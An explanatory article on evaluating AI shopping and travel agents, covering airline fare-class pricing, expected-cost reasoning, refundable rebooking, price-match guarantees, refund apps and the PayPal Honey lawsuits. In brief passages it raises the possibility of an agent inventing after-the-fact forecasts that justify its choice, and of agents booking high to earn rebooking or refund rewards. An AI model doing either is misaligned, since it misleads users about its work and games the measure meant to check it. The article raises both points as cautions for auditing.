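An airline files a list of fares for a flight in advance, then decides day by day how many seats to sell at each one. Different departments do the two jobs, as Williams (2021), in *The Welfare Effects of Dynamic Pricing*, explains. Each fare belongs to a fare class, which airlines label with a letter, and many fares have a purchase deadline. Williams gives an example from Alaska Airlines:

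| Fare class | One-way fare | Purchase deadline |
|---|---|---|
| L (saver) | $174.60 | 14 days before departure |
| L | $189.60 | 14 days before departure |
| Q | $217.60 | 14 days before departure |
| Y | $334.00 | None |

If the airline stops selling class L, the cheapest ticket rises to $217.60, although nobody has changed a fare. Once the 14-day deadline passes, only the $334 fare is left, even if the plane is half empty.

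Airlines close a cheap fare class to save seats for people who will pay more later. Kenneth Littlewood of the British airline BOAC published the basic rule in 1972. The airline should hold back a seat if the chance of selling it later at the high fare, multiplied by that fare, is more than the low fare it could get now. With fares of $334 and $174.60, it should hold the seat if that chance is above about 52% (174.60/334).

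Suppose the airline forecasts a 60% chance that a late buyer will take the seat for $334. Holding the seat is worth about $200, so the airline doesn't sell it for $174.60. If bookings then come in slowly and the chance drops to 45%, holding the seat is worth only about $150, and the airline starts selling the $174.60 fare again. A fare can therefore drop a week after an agent books because the airline has lowered its forecast. The large US airline studied in *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) uses Expected Marginal Seat Revenue, a version of this rule for many fare classes.

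Williams tracked 12,119 flights over their last 60 days before departure, in 2012 and 2019. The average fare rose from about $200 to nearly $400, with jumps at the purchase deadlines. Each fare changed about once every six days. It tended to rise after someone booked and to stay the same or fall when nobody did. Close to departure it rose either way, since late buyers are less sensitive to price.

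Well before departure, prices rose and fell about equally often. Waiting a week to book is therefore a much fairer gamble for an agent six weeks before departure than 15 days before, when a deadline is about to pass.

Most of these routes had only one airline flying nonstop. On the few competitive routes Williams checked, the systematic fare increases were smaller and decreases were more frequent, so waiting may be less risky there.

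The rise in fares before departure can benefit people who book early. Williams estimated that changing fares over time, rather than charging one price throughout, lowered prices for leisure travelers and increased seat sales by 2.7%. Business travelers paid much more, and travelers as a whole were 6.3% worse off.

A fare increase doesn't always mean a flight is filling up. Hortaçsu and colleagues used an airline's internal data and found that its prices did not look like the choices of a single decision-maker. According to an earlier abstract of *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, the airline's teams coordinated poorly and relied on persistently biased forecasts, and fixing one team's biases made little difference. An outsider can't easily deduce what such an airline will charge next week, but persistent errors may leave patterns that software can learn from past prices.

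### The expected cost of waiting

Suppose fares for similar flights suggest three possible prices a week after the agent finds the $320 fare. The table gives two forecasts the agent might have had.

| Fare a week later | Chance if a rise is more likely | Chance if a fall is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| $290 | 25% | 50% |
| $320 | 45% | 40% |
| $380 | 30% | 10% |
| **Expected cost of waiting** | **$330.50** | **$311.00** |

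With the first forecast, waiting would have cost $10.50 more on average, so the agent was right to book even though the fare then fell. With the second, waiting would have saved $9 on average, so booking was probably a mistake. That would still be true if the fare had gone up to $380.

Now suppose the user looks back after the trip and finds that the lowest fare in the six weeks was $275, on one afternoon in the fourth week. By this standard, the agent paid $45 too much. The agent can at best tie, because the day it bought the ticket is one of the days compared. The comparison measures how much the agent could have saved by knowing all the future fares in advance.

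The expected cost alone doesn't settle whether to book or wait. An agent that waits a week can decide to wait again, which makes waiting a little more attractive. But the flight might sell out, as about 16% of the flights in Williams's data did. Someone on a tight budget may also reasonably pay $9 more on average to avoid a 10% chance of a $380 fare.

The agent also has to record its forecast before it books. If the user asks for one afterward, the agent can easily produce probabilities that justify whatever it did.

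The user can learn little about the quality of the forecasts from a single booking. Under the first forecast, the fare a week later has a standard deviation of about $35, more than three times the $10.50 expected advantage of booking. The user would need about 43 similar bookings for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. This test is practical for a company with hundreds of trips a year but not for a family with two.

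Even 43 bookings may be too few if one event affects them all. Forecasters expected airfares to fall in 2026, but fares rose 23.4% as jet fuel reached $152 a barrel, according to Money Talks News' *What Happened to the Cheap Flights Travelers Were Promised?* (2026). In August, average fares for Thanksgiving were 31% higher than a year earlier (CBS News' *Thanksgiving airfares are soaring, driving down flight bookings for the holiday*). An agent that put off booking because of those forecasts could have lost money on every trip that year without being careless. Its reasoning would still have been weak if it relied only on the forecasts, because a forecast of the year's average fare doesn't show what one flight will cost next week.

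### Fare forecasts from Hamlet to Hopper

The best-known early attempt to time airline ticket purchases was Hamlet, a program that Etzioni, Tuchinda and colleagues described in *To buy or not to buy* (2003). Over 41 days, they recorded more than 12,000 prices with software that queried the web every three hours (USC Viterbi, *To buy, or not to buy?*, 2003). They couldn't see how many seats were unsold, so Hamlet had to learn from the prices alone. The price of one flight varied by more than $2,000 depending on the day of purchase, according to the University of Washington.

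Hamlet advised simulated passengers to buy or wait, and saved 341 of them a total of $198,074. Etzioni and colleagues also calculated that perfect knowledge of future prices would have saved $320,572, so Hamlet achieved about 62% of the possible savings. Some passengers couldn't save anything because they were buying too close to departure.

The result was impressive for such a small dataset and suggests that fares in 2003 followed patterns a program could learn. But the passengers were simulated, and the prices covered only two routes over six weeks. The university's press release gives 607 passengers and a score approaching 90%. Those figures don't match the paper and may come from a different run.

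Hamlet's methods became the basis of Farecast, a website that told travelers whether to buy now or later. According to *Farecast.com* (Etzioni, 2006), the site was searching for patterns in over 50 billion fare observations when it opened to the public in June 2006. Farecast's simulations supposedly showed that it predicted prices accurately, but the company did not release the details. Microsoft bought Farecast in 2008 and later dropped the predictions.

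Google Flights and the travel app Hopper now offer similar advice. Google shows whether a fare is low, typical or high for the route, and can alert the user when the fare changes. Hopper recommends either buying or waiting, and has advertised 95% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a correct prediction. If fares on a route rise nine times out of ten, a program that always recommends buying will be right 90% of the time.

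Both companies have also sold or given away protection against a wrong forecast. In 2023 Google began piloting a price guarantee for some trips departing from the US and booked through Google. If the fare fell before departure, Google paid the difference, up to $500 a year. It offered the guarantee only on fares it was confident would not fall, so a user could expect few payments. The guarantee did not cover users who waited because Google advised it and then saw the fare rise.

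With Hopper's price freeze, the user pays a fee to hold a fare for a limited time, then pays either the frozen fare or the current one, whichever is lower. Hopper limits how large an increase it will cover. Suppose a one-week freeze on the $320 fare costs $12, which Hopper doesn't count toward the ticket. Under the first forecast, the user has a 25% chance of paying $290 and a 75% chance of paying $320, which averages $312.50, or $324.50 with the fee. Booking at $320 is therefore better for someone who is sure to travel, while the freeze makes more sense for someone who might not go.

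Older fare patterns may also be becoming less useful for predicting prices. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes* that airlines are replacing rules of thumb, such as raising fares by 20% once a flight is a quarter full, with AI that weighs dozens of variables and adjusts prices continuously. Constantin expects fewer bargains on busy routes and perhaps lower fares on quiet ones. A forecasting program trained on fares set by the old rules would then recommend waiting for bargains that no longer appear.

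### Refundable rooms and changeable tickets

When the room's price drops to $510, the agent can rebook it at the new rate and then cancel the first booking, which saves the user $90. The refundable rate lets the user benefit from any price drop before the cancellation deadline, without the risk of a price rise.

Hotels usually charge more for a refundable booking. Suppose the agent could have prepaid $540 for the same room with no refund, and the refundable rate had a 40% chance of falling to $510 and a 60% chance of staying at $600 or rising.

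| | Refundable | Prepaid |
|---|---|---|
| Price at booking | $600.00 | $540.00 |
| Final cost if the refundable rate falls | $510.00 | $540.00 |
| Expected cost if the user is certain to travel | $564.00 | $540.00 |
| Expected cost if there is a 10% chance of canceling the trip | $507.60 | $540.00 |

If the user was certain to travel, the agent should have prepaid, even though the refundable room turned out $30 cheaper. If the trip had a 10% chance of being canceled, the refundable rate was the better choice by about $32. A price check that only compares $600 with $540 would lower the agent's score in both cases.

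After a refundable booking, the agent's main mistake would be to stop checking the price. If it checks every day and rebooks whenever the price falls, the user pays the lowest rate it found before the cancellation deadline. Although the lowest price in hindsight is an unfair standard for a ticket that can't be changed, it is reasonable for a refundable room, at least if that price lasted long enough for a daily check to catch it.

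The new booking has to be for the same type of room on the same terms, including breakfast, cancellation rights and any resort fee. Because hotel comparison sites can leave out offers, the agent should check the hotel's own website too. It should also confirm the new booking before canceling the old one.

Some airline tickets give the user a weaker version of the same right. In the US, when a customer books directly with an airline at least a week before departure, the airline generally has to either let them cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or hold the fare for that long. After that, several large airlines let customers with most standard economy tickets switch to a lower fare without a fee, but the airlines refund the difference as credit toward a future flight. The cheapest "basic" tickets often don't allow this.

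If the user values the credit as much as cash, booking a changeable ticket at once has a lower expected cost than waiting under both earlier forecasts. The expected cost is $312.50 instead of $330.50 under the first and $305 instead of $311 under the second, because the user gets a credit if the fare falls and pays no more if it rises. For someone who flies once every few years, a $30 credit may be worth almost nothing, in which case the earlier comparison applies.

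These searches cost travel companies money. Ali (2026), in *The Two-Sided AI Squeeze That Only Travel Faces*, writes that the industry could afford to answer searches because people eventually stop browsing, but AI agents don't. Checking one room every hour for 40 days takes 960 searches, compared with 40 for a daily check. Hotels and airlines could respond by limiting agents' searches or charging more for refundable rates, which would reduce the gains from rebooking.

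### How companies audit human travel agents

Companies had to check agents' bookings long before AI. Many use the "lowest logical fare", the cheapest fare available at the time of booking that fits the company's travel rules. The rules typically set how far the departure can be from the requested time, how many stops are acceptable and which cabin the employee may use. The travel agency records this fare with the booking, along with the reason if the employee chose a more expensive one.

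Suppose an employee asks to leave at 9:00 and books a $320 nonstop flight departing then. The search also found a $280 nonstop flight at 7:30 and a $210 one-stop flight at 9:30.

| Company rule | Lowest logical fare | Missed saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nonstop, within one hour | $320 | $0 |
| Nonstop, within two hours | $280 | $40 |
| Up to one stop, within two hours | $210 | $110 |

The booking is the same in each row, so the missed saving depends on rules someone chose. An employer might reasonably decide that saving $110 isn't worth a three-hour layover for someone with a meeting that afternoon.

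The agency regularly reports the total missed savings, usually with the reasons employees gave. A pattern across many trips is more useful than one entry. If an employee declines the cheaper flight 20 times and always picks the airline where they collect miles, the employer may want to discuss it.

These records solve the worst problem with checking a price later, because the search happens at the moment of booking. An AI agent could easily keep the same record for an individual user who sets rules in advance. But a travel agency that records its own lowest logical fare is checking its own work. If its search misses a $250 fare, the booking and the benchmark will both be wrong, and the report will show no missed saving. A search run at the same time by separate software would be better evidence.

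After the booking, other services search again for a lower price on the same flight or type of room, as Yapta did for flights and Tripbam did for hotels. They either alert the agency or rebook the trip if the saving is larger than the cost of the change.

The amount an agent saves by rebooking is a poor measure of how well it booked. An agent that books a room for $600 and later rebooks it at $510 can report a $90 saving. An agent that waits and books at $510 reports no saving, although its user pays the same. If a company rewarded agents for rebooking savings, it would encourage them to book at high prices and rebook later.

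| Check | What it fixes | What it leaves to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest logical fare | The time of the search and the travel rules | Whether the rules suit the trip and the search was wide enough |
| Missed-savings report | The same, over many trips | Whether the reasons for declining a fare were good |
| Search after booking | The flight or room and its terms | Whether the agent should have expected the drop |
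| Expected cost of waiting | What the agent knew at the time | Whether its forecast was reasonable |
| Lowest price in hindsight | The flight or room | Whether anyone could have picked that day |

### Fares that differ by sales channel

A search can miss the lowest fare because airlines don't offer every fare everywhere. They pay to sell through the older reservation systems that many travel agencies use, and some add a surcharge there or keep their best fares for their own websites and newer connections. In 2023 American Airlines removed many fares from the older systems to push agencies toward the newer connections. It reversed that policy in 2024 after losing business customers.

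Suppose the agent paid $320 through a booking site while the airline's own website was charging $305 for the same ticket. The user could have bought it there, so the agent overpaid by $15. A lowest logical fare taken only from the booking site would miss this overpayment. If the $305 fare was instead available only on a website for a company's employees, and the user doesn't work there, the $15 difference is benchmark error.

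### Delta's AI pricing

Comparing fares gets harder if an airline can tailor them to the person searching. Delta Air Lines has been the main focus of the dispute over such pricing since it began using software from the Israeli company Fetcherr to set fares. In the summer of 2025, Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told investors that the airline was using the software for about 3% of the flights it sold and planned to use it for more.

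Three senators asked Delta whether it was using personal data to set fares. In its reply of July 31, Delta (2025) denied ever using, testing or planning to use individualized prices based on personal data. It wrote that Fetcherr received no personal information, that Fetcherr's software worked from aggregated data, and that Delta's analysts oversaw the software's recommendations. It also pointed out that airlines file their fares publicly through ATPCO, an industry data company, and that anyone can compare prices on Delta's website without signing in.

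Critics compared this with what Delta had told investors. Its then president, Glen Hauenstein, had described fares for "that flight, on that time, to you, the individual", according to a November letter from the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025). Senator Ruben Gallego, one of the three who had written to Delta, said the use of aggregated data was welcome news if true, but accused the airline of telling investors one thing and the public another (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Statement on Delta's Response to His Letter on AI-Based Pricing*).

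Both statements could be accurate if they refer to different times. Leff (2026), in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs*, accepts that Delta's denial describes its current system but argues that it doesn't address where the airline is heading. Delta aims to merge the team that sets fares with the team that decides which ones are available, and to generate one price for each shopping request. Better coordination inside an airline may not help travelers. Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated the large US airline they studied acting as a single, rational decision-maker and found that welfare would be lower than under its existing pricing.

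Leff also argues that an airline doesn't need to know who someone is to estimate what they will pay. It could use the device, the sales channel, searches from the same session, or whether the customer arrived through a corporate portal. Whether that counts as personalized pricing depends partly on the definition, but two people could see different fares either way.

Delta also points to its publicly filed fares and says all customers have access to the same fares under the same objective criteria. Like the Alaska Airlines list, the filing shows the possible fares, but the price a customer sees depends on which fare classes are open when they search. The filing alone doesn't prove Delta's claim because it doesn't show which classes each customer was offered.

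Leff expects competition to limit any abuse, since a second airline can profit by undercutting the first. This is plausible on busy routes, but less so on the kind Williams studied, which have one nonstop airline and no nearby alternative airport. Routes that met Williams's criteria carried roughly 14% of US traffic.

*Delta Air Lines Sued Over Alleged AI Surveillance Pricing* (Novak, 2026) reports that eight plaintiffs, who want to represent a larger class of customers, are suing Delta, Fetcherr and Sabre, a travel technology company, in a federal court in Georgia. They allege that Delta gives customer data to Fetcherr and Sabre, that the two companies' AI uses it to decide what people pay, and that Delta breaks its privacy policy's promise to offer "the lowest applicable published fare". They also point to Delta's policy of collecting information from credit checking agencies and other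 outside sources, though collecting such data doesn't prove that Delta uses it to set fares. On December 7, 2026, Delta declined to comment on the lawsuit but repeated its denial almost word for word.

Delta is also one of nine companies, along with United and JetBlue, that the FTC ordered in October to explain their pricing. Wenk (2026), in *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing*, reports that the agency now thinks it "learned nothing" about actual pricing decisions from its 2024 study because it questioned only middlemen. None of the nine had to answer before December 12. The FTC can study airlines, but Leff notes that the Department of Transportation, not the FTC, has the power to act against their unfair or deceptive practices, and that federal law prevents states from applying their personalized pricing bans to airfares.

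Another airline's fare may not be an independent benchmark either. In November 2026, two ticket buyers sued Delta, United, American and other airlines in Seattle, alleging that the airlines kept fares high by sharing dynamic pricing information through ATPCO (Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*). If the buyers are right, rival airlines' fares were also higher than under normal competition.

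A user worried about personalized fares can search for the same flight on the airline's website, without signing in, before the agent pays. If the agent's signed-in fare is $320 and the anonymous fare is $305, the user can normally buy the cheaper ticket as a guest, so paying $320 would mean overpaying by $15. The Instacart shoppers had no such option, because a price shown to another account might not have been available on theirs. Matching fares are weaker evidence that the fare isn't personalized, since the airline may recognize the device and a single match could be chance.

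## Price-match guarantees and automatic refund claims

Some shops and credit cards refund the difference if a price falls soon after a purchase, so a later price check can get the customer money back, much as it can with a refundable hotel room. With a price-match guarantee, a shop promises to match a lower price the customer finds, sometimes at a rival. Many shops also refund the difference if they cut their own price within a few weeks of the sale. Card price protection is a similar promise from the credit card issuer.

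Paperwork used to put people off claiming, according to Consumer Reports. About ten years ago, start-ups began doing it for them.

### Paribus and Earny

Paribus searched a user's email for receipts from shops such as Amazon, Best Buy, Walmart and Target, then watched for a lower price during each shop's refund period, according to PYMNTS's *Capital One Buys Price Match Startup Paribus*. Earny, which launched in May 2016, worked similarly and could also claim refunds through a user's credit card. Both kept 25% of each refund, so if the price of a purchase dropped by $20, the user got $15.

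Amazon began rejecting Earny's claims two days after the app's launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As apps make it easier to seek refunds, Amazon limits its reimbursement policy* (2016). About 30% of Earny's business came from Amazon, which would now give such refunds only on televisions. Amazon called its earlier refunds exceptions and denied that its policy had changed. It had ended a formal 30-day refund guarantee years before, according to Consumerist's *Amazon Ends Post-Order Price Guarantee* (2008), so customer service staff may have given the later refunds at their own discretion.

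Amazon also cited customers' security, according to HotHardware's *Amazon Nixes Courtesy Post-Sale Price Match Refunds, Says It’s Protecting Customer Security*. That concern was reasonable, since a service with access to someone's inbox can read far more than their receipts.

The bank Capital One bought Paribus and later ran the service as Capital One Shopping Price Protection. It closed the service in January 2023, according to FinanceBuzz. Earny was still operating in March 2025, when Money Done Right's *Earny Review 2025* described it mainly as a cash-back app. Users had to pay a monthly or annual fee for price protection.

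An AI purchasing agent could do the same job with less access to the user's email, because it already has the receipt for anything it bought. It can also identify the exact model and could ask for the refund through Best Buy's or Target's online chat.

### Why card issuers cut price protection

Citi's price protection program, Price Rewind, paid nearly 25,000 refunds worth $787,000 in 2015, according to Bank Automation News. In 2017 it paid more than 575,000, worth $18.7 million, according to The Points Guy's *Explosion in Claims Force Changes to Credit Card Price Protection Policies* (2018).

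The number of refunds grew 23-fold in two years. The 2015 count may not cover the whole year, but even if the true number was twice as high, the increase would still be more than elevenfold. The average refund barely changed, from about $31 to $33.

In July 2018 Citi cut its price protection limits from $500 to $200 per item and from $2,500 to $1,000 per year, and it ended the benefit in September 2019. Chase dropped price protection in August 2018, and its *What is credit card price protection and how does it work?* confirms that the bank doesn't currently offer the benefit.

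The Points Guy blamed bots and suggested that issuers could have set a minimum claim, to avoid processing refunds of 42 cents. The issuers cited low usage. Both explanations could be right if most cardholders never claimed but a small group used apps to claim often.

Discover also announced that it would end price protection in October 2018, but its decision is harder to blame on bots. Customers had to phone before making a claim, which partly shielded Discover from the apps. Discover said too few people used the benefit.

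Some credit cards still offer price protection. According to BestCards, Capital One's World and World Elite Mastercards allow up to four claims per year, each for up to $250 and made within 120 days. Doctor of Credit's *Capital One Adds Price Protection To Their World Mastercards* explains that a lower price at another shop also counts. Issuers can change these terms, so it's worth checking the card's current benefit guide. With only four claims per year, an agent would have to save them for the largest price drops.

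### What shops match now

Large US retailers now offer much less protection after a sale than a card like this does. The table covers online orders and is based on Best Buy's *Price Match Guarantee*, which took effect in January 2026, and on the policies of Target, Walmart and Amazon.

| Shop | Matches rivals at the time of sale | Period for later price drops | Whose later price counts |
|---|---|---|---|
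| Best Buy | Yes, selected rivals | Return period, usually up to 15 days | Best Buy's |
| Target | No | 14 days | Target's |
| Walmart | No | None | Nobody's |
| Amazon | No | None, except for pre-orders | Amazon's, for pre-orders |

Best Buy matches the prices of selected rivals, including Amazon, Target and Walmart, and gives its paid members 60 days to return most products, according to *Here are the price-matching policies for Best Buy, GameStop, and others*. An agent has to request a match with a rival before it pays, but Best Buy Canada matches rivals' prices for 30 days after a purchase.

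Target used to match many competitors' prices. It cut the list to Amazon and Walmart in August 2024, according to Doctor of Credit's *Target Price Match Policy Changes* (2024), and stopped matching any competitor's prices in July 2025, according to DontPayFull.

Walmart's stores match the price of an identical item on Walmart's website, though the manager on duty has the final decision. Irons adds that the item must be in stock online and that special-event prices, such as Black Friday deals, don't count. Walmart once had a refund app, Savings Catcher, which replaced price matching at many stores. It later dropped the app, arguing that its prices were already the lowest so often that it no longer needed one, according to The Krazy Coupon Lady.

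Even within the refund period, many lower prices don't qualify:

| Type of lower price | Best Buy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| From a marketplace seller | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| For members only | Doesn't count | Counts if it is an automatic Target Circle deal |
| With a coupon | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| In a limited-time sale | Rivals' daily, hourly and Black Friday sales don't count | Counts only while the price is valid |
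| On an out-of-stock item | Doesn't count | No specific rule |

Both shops also require the item to be identical, including the model number and color. Consumers' Checkbook points out that many retailers avoid matching prices by selling products that shoppers can't find elsewhere.

### Orders placed by agents and prices quoted to them

Neither Best Buy nor Target mentions AI agents in its policy. If an agent orders from the shop's own website through the user's account, the purchase should qualify like any other.

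An order placed outside a retailer's own website may not qualify for its price-match guarantee. Best Buy excludes purchases from its "Marketplace store on a third-party website", and gives Amazon, eBay and Google as examples. It is unclear whether this exclusion would apply to a checkout inside Google's AI Mode. An agent can avoid the problem by ordering on Best Buy's own website.

A price quoted only to an agent usually can't support a claim. Best Buy matches prices "available to all customers", which rules out a private offer. Target must be able to verify the lower price, which must still be valid when the user makes the claim, so a screenshot or a tracker's record of yesterday's sale isn't enough. Microsoft's Canadian store explicitly excludes other retailers' "targeted / personalized offers" and prices that appear only after a customer logs in.

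### One purchase and six lower prices

Suppose an agent buys headphones from Best Buy's website for $200 without asking for a price match. Amazon is selling the same model for $190 on the same terms, and nobody is charging less. The user isn't a paid Best Buy member and has 15 days to return the headphones.

| Day | Lower price | Refund available from Best Buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $190 at Amazon | None once the sale is complete |
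| 4 | $175 for Best Buy's paid members | None |
| 6 | $180 for all Best Buy customers | $20 |
| 9 | $165 at Target | None |
| 12 | $160 from a marketplace seller on Best Buy's website | None |
| 20 | $150 for all Best Buy customers | None, because the period has ended |

Only the day 6 price leads to a refund. If the agent claims it, Best Buy pays the full measured gap:

200 - 180 = (200 - 190) + (190 - 180)

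20 = 10 + 10

The agent overpaid by $10, because it could have bought from Amazon or asked Best Buy to match Amazon's price. The other $10 of the refund is benchmark error, since the $180 price didn't exist on the day of the purchase. If Amazon had also been charging $200 that day, the refund would still have been $20, even though the agent would have done nothing wrong.

A successful claim therefore proves that a lower qualifying price existed, not that the agent was at fault. The agent may be at fault even when a claim fails. If Best Buy had kept its price at $200, the user would have received nothing, although the agent had overpaid by $10.

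The user may have other ways to get money back. On day 9, they could return the unopened headphones and buy them from Target for $165, $15 less than they would have paid after Best Buy's refund. GOBankingRates' *Does Amazon Price Match?* also suggests returns for Amazon customers, since Amazon doesn't refund later price drops. With an eligible Capital One card, the user might instead file a claim based on the $165 price or wait for the $150 one, depending on the card's exclusions.

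To judge the agent, the user should record both the $200 it paid at the time and the $180 the headphones cost after the refund. Paying an agent a share of refunds, as Earny's users did, creates the same bad incentive as rewarding it for rebooking savings.

### How a guarantee can raise prices

A guarantee can let buyers get something they need today without worrying that it will be cheaper next week. It may also help them find a cheap shop, since a shop with low prices has less to lose by promising to match its rivals.

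But a guarantee can also let a shop charge different customers different prices. Suppose a shop with a guarantee charges $100 for a toaster that a rival sells for $90. Patient shoppers who look around pay $90, while people in a hurry pay $100. The shop keeps the patient shoppers without lowering its price for everyone else.

Economists also worry that guarantees discourage rivals from cutting prices. Suppose two shops each sell 100 toasters at $100, and each toaster costs them $70. Both earn $3,000. If the second shop cuts its price to $90 and attracts 60 of the first shop's customers, it earns:

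160 × $20 = $3,200

The price cut is worthwhile unless the first shop matches the $90 price for all its customers. If it does, those customers have no reason to leave. The second shop still sells 100 toasters and earns only $2,000, so it does better to keep charging $100. The guarantee therefore keeps both shops' prices high, even though it sounds like a promise of low prices.

Zhuo (2017), in *Do Low-Price Guarantees Guarantee Low Prices?*, found evidence of this at Amazon. Target and Best Buy had announced that they would match Amazon's prices, and Target made its guarantee year-round in January 2013 (MPR News, *Target unveils year-round online price match*, 2013). Zhuo used software to extract Amazon's prices from online price trackers' charts and compared the prices before and after the announcements.

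Zhuo used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in the affected prices with the change in a comparison group to account for anything that moved all prices at the time. Zhuo also used a regression discontinuity analysis, which looks for a sudden jump in prices at the announcement. Zhuo estimated that the guarantees raised Amazon's prices by six percentage points, with larger increases for items that were initially cheaper.

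This is good evidence that guarantees can raise a rival's prices, because it covers a wide range of products and its two methods agree. But it comes from one episode more than a decade ago, and Amazon's prices alone don't show whether Target's and Best Buy's customers were better or worse off. Researchers could use Target's withdrawal in 2025 to test the result again. If Zhuo's explanation still holds, Amazon may have lowered its prices on products that Target sells, at least where Best Buy doesn't also match them.

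Low-price promises can also raise prices through a shop's suppliers. Foster School of Business' *When the Lowest Price Can Cost Consumers More* describes research by Leela Nageswaran and co-authors, prompted by California's lawsuit against Amazon. They found that consumers can pay more when a dominant retailer combines a low-price promise with contracts that make suppliers protect its profit margin.

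As with Amazon's Buy Box rule, a check on one purchase would miss both effects.

### If agents claimed every refund

Shops can afford refund guarantees partly because many customers don't claim. Suppose a shop buys kettles for $25 each and sells 1,000 of them at $50. A week later, it could cut the price to $40 and sell another 500, making a profit of $7,500 on them. But it has promised to refund the $10 difference to any earlier buyer who asks.

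| Share of earlier buyers who claim | Refunds | Gain from cutting the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 | $7,000 |
| 75% | $7,500 | $0 |
| 100% | $10,000 | -$2,500 |

If agents claim refunds for every earlier buyer, the shop loses money by cutting the price, so it may wait until the refund period ends. Those buyers then get no refund, and the 500 people who would have bought a kettle for $40 have to wait or go without.

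Agents could also help shops discourage rivals from cutting prices. In the toaster example, the second shop could still attract customers who found it too much trouble to claim a match from the first. If an agent makes the claim automatically, those customers have less reason to switch. But agents also make it easier to compare shops and buy from the cheapest, which gives shops more reason to cut prices when their rivals don't offer guarantees.

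Judging by what happened with Paribus and Earny, many shops would probably restrict or end their guarantees. When Target announced its 2013 guarantee, Joel Bines of the consulting firm AlixPartners warned that such policies could become "profit draining" as more people searched online for lower prices. Shops could limit the number of claims or require a phone call, though an AI agent may be able to make the call. They could also replace public price cuts with coupons and member prices, which often don't qualify for refunds. Public prices would then be less useful as benchmarks, even for shoppers who never claim refunds.

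A shop could instead refund every eligible customer automatically. According to Amazon's *About the Pre-Order Price Guarantee*, a customer who pre-orders an eligible physical product pays the lowest price Amazon offers between the order and the end of the release date. If the product ships early and the price then falls by the end of the release date, Amazon refunds the difference to the customer's card within 48 hours. The customer doesn't have to notice the price drop or make a claim. The guarantee excludes prices from other sellers and discounts that require joining a program.

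## PayPal Honey: a savings tool paid by commission

Paribus and Earny, the refund apps, took a share of what they recovered for each user. Honey, a browser extension that looks for coupons at checkout, is free for shoppers and earns affiliate commission from shops. PayPal bought it for about $4 billion in 2020.

YouTubers, bloggers and other online creators have since sued Honey, accusing it of taking commissions that shops owed them. Shoppers have also sued, accusing it of promising the best coupons while letting shops keep better ones out. The creators have had more success in court, but only the shoppers' complaint concerns the price a buyer pays.

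### How the last click earns the commission

Judge Beth Labson Freeman summarized the creators' account in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026). According to the creators, a typical sale goes like this:

1. A creator recommends a product and posts a link to the shop's website. The link contains an ID that belongs to the creator.
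2. A viewer clicks the link, and the shop stores the ID in a cookie, a small file in the viewer's browser.
3. At the checkout, Honey opens a pop-up offering to look for coupons, and the shopper clicks on it.
4. Honey opens a hidden tab for a couple of seconds. This imitates a click on an affiliate link and replaces the creator's ID with Honey's.
5. The shopper pays. The shop reads the ID in the cookie and credits Honey with the sale.

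The swap works because most shops use last-click attribution, which gives the whole commission to the owner of the last link the shopper used. The creator who persuaded the shopper to buy gets nothing if another ID replaces theirs a minute before payment. Commissions can reach 40% of the sale price.

The creators' lawyers allege that until at least December 2024, Honey replaced the ID after any click on the pop-up, even when the shopper was only closing it and Honey hadn't looked for a coupon (Sharp, Tan, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2026, *Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint*).

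Affiliate networks, which handle contracts and payments between shops and creators, have "stand-down" rules against this. If a creator's ID is already in the browser, an extension must leave it alone. The lawyers allege that Honey followed the rule when the user seemed to be a compliance tester and ignored it for ordinary shoppers. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the signs it allegedly looked for included a new account, few cashback points and a past visit to an affiliate network's website.

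The lawyers' best evidence is a pair of test purchases. Their expert clicked a link from a creator called Justin Tech Tips and bought something from Dell without using Honey, and the creator received a commission. When the expert repeated the purchase with Honey, the creator's ID was overwritten and he received no commission. Because only the use of Honey changed, the comparison isolates its effect well, but it is one pair of purchases at one shop, made for one side of a lawsuit. For the other ten creators, the lawyers rely on further allegations and a statistical simulation, which put the chance that each had lost at least one commission at 100%.

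### PayPal's defense

PayPal's general answer, Net Influencer reported, is that Honey follows industry rules, including last-click attribution. In court, PayPal pointed out that Dell's contract with creators allows "approved ad-supported software" as a marketing channel, and argued that Honey can therefore be credited with the last click too. Freeman replied that PayPal had not explained why this phrase would include Honey.

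PayPal's strongest argument was that many sales would not happen without Honey's coupons and rewards. Suppose 100 people click a creator's link and reach the checkout. Sixty of them would buy without Honey, but Honey raises that to 70, and all 70 buyers click on its pop-up. Honey added 10 sales, but under last-click attribution it gets all 70 commissions, including 60 that the creator would otherwise have received. Freeman accepted that some sales may depend on Honey, but said this would affect how much PayPal owes, not whether the creators can sue.

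On the stand-down rules, PayPal said in January 2026 that it had only recently discovered the code responsible, that the code predated its purchase of Honey, and that it affected less than 0.1% of Honey's traffic. PayPal also said Honey supports billions of shopping trips a year, so 0.1% could mean a million trips for every billion.

MegaLag, the New Zealand YouTuber whose videos started the scandal, disputes this reply. According to PPC Land's account of his investigation, Honey kept the rules on its servers and could change which users they covered without updating the extension. In 2023 the rules allegedly covered nearly everyone. A percentage measured after Honey had narrowed them would be weak evidence about the earlier years. MegaLag also says that on December 18, 2025, PayPal received a request for comment describing the code, but didn't switch the code off until January 13, the day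 after a large affiliate network expelled Honey.

### Whether shops controlled the coupons

Honey advertised that it would test "every coupon code on the internet" and apply the best one, according to the creators' complaint. In the US case *White v. PayPal*, shoppers allege that Honey instead favors codes from its partner shops and gives users "inferior discounts, or no discounts at all" (quoted in *If You Don’t Keep Good Records* on Eric Goldman's blog).

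A group of British users made a similar allegation in *Campbell v. Honey Science*. According to *Orrick Secures Dismissal of Class Action Against PayPal Over Subsidiary’s Marketing Claims* (Black, 2026), they cited language in Honey's agreements with shops suggesting that partners had total control over which codes to add or remove. They also cited a Honey help page for shops that appeared to say a partner's codes didn't have to give the lowest price. 9to5Google also reports an accusation that Honey hid coupons at a shop's request.

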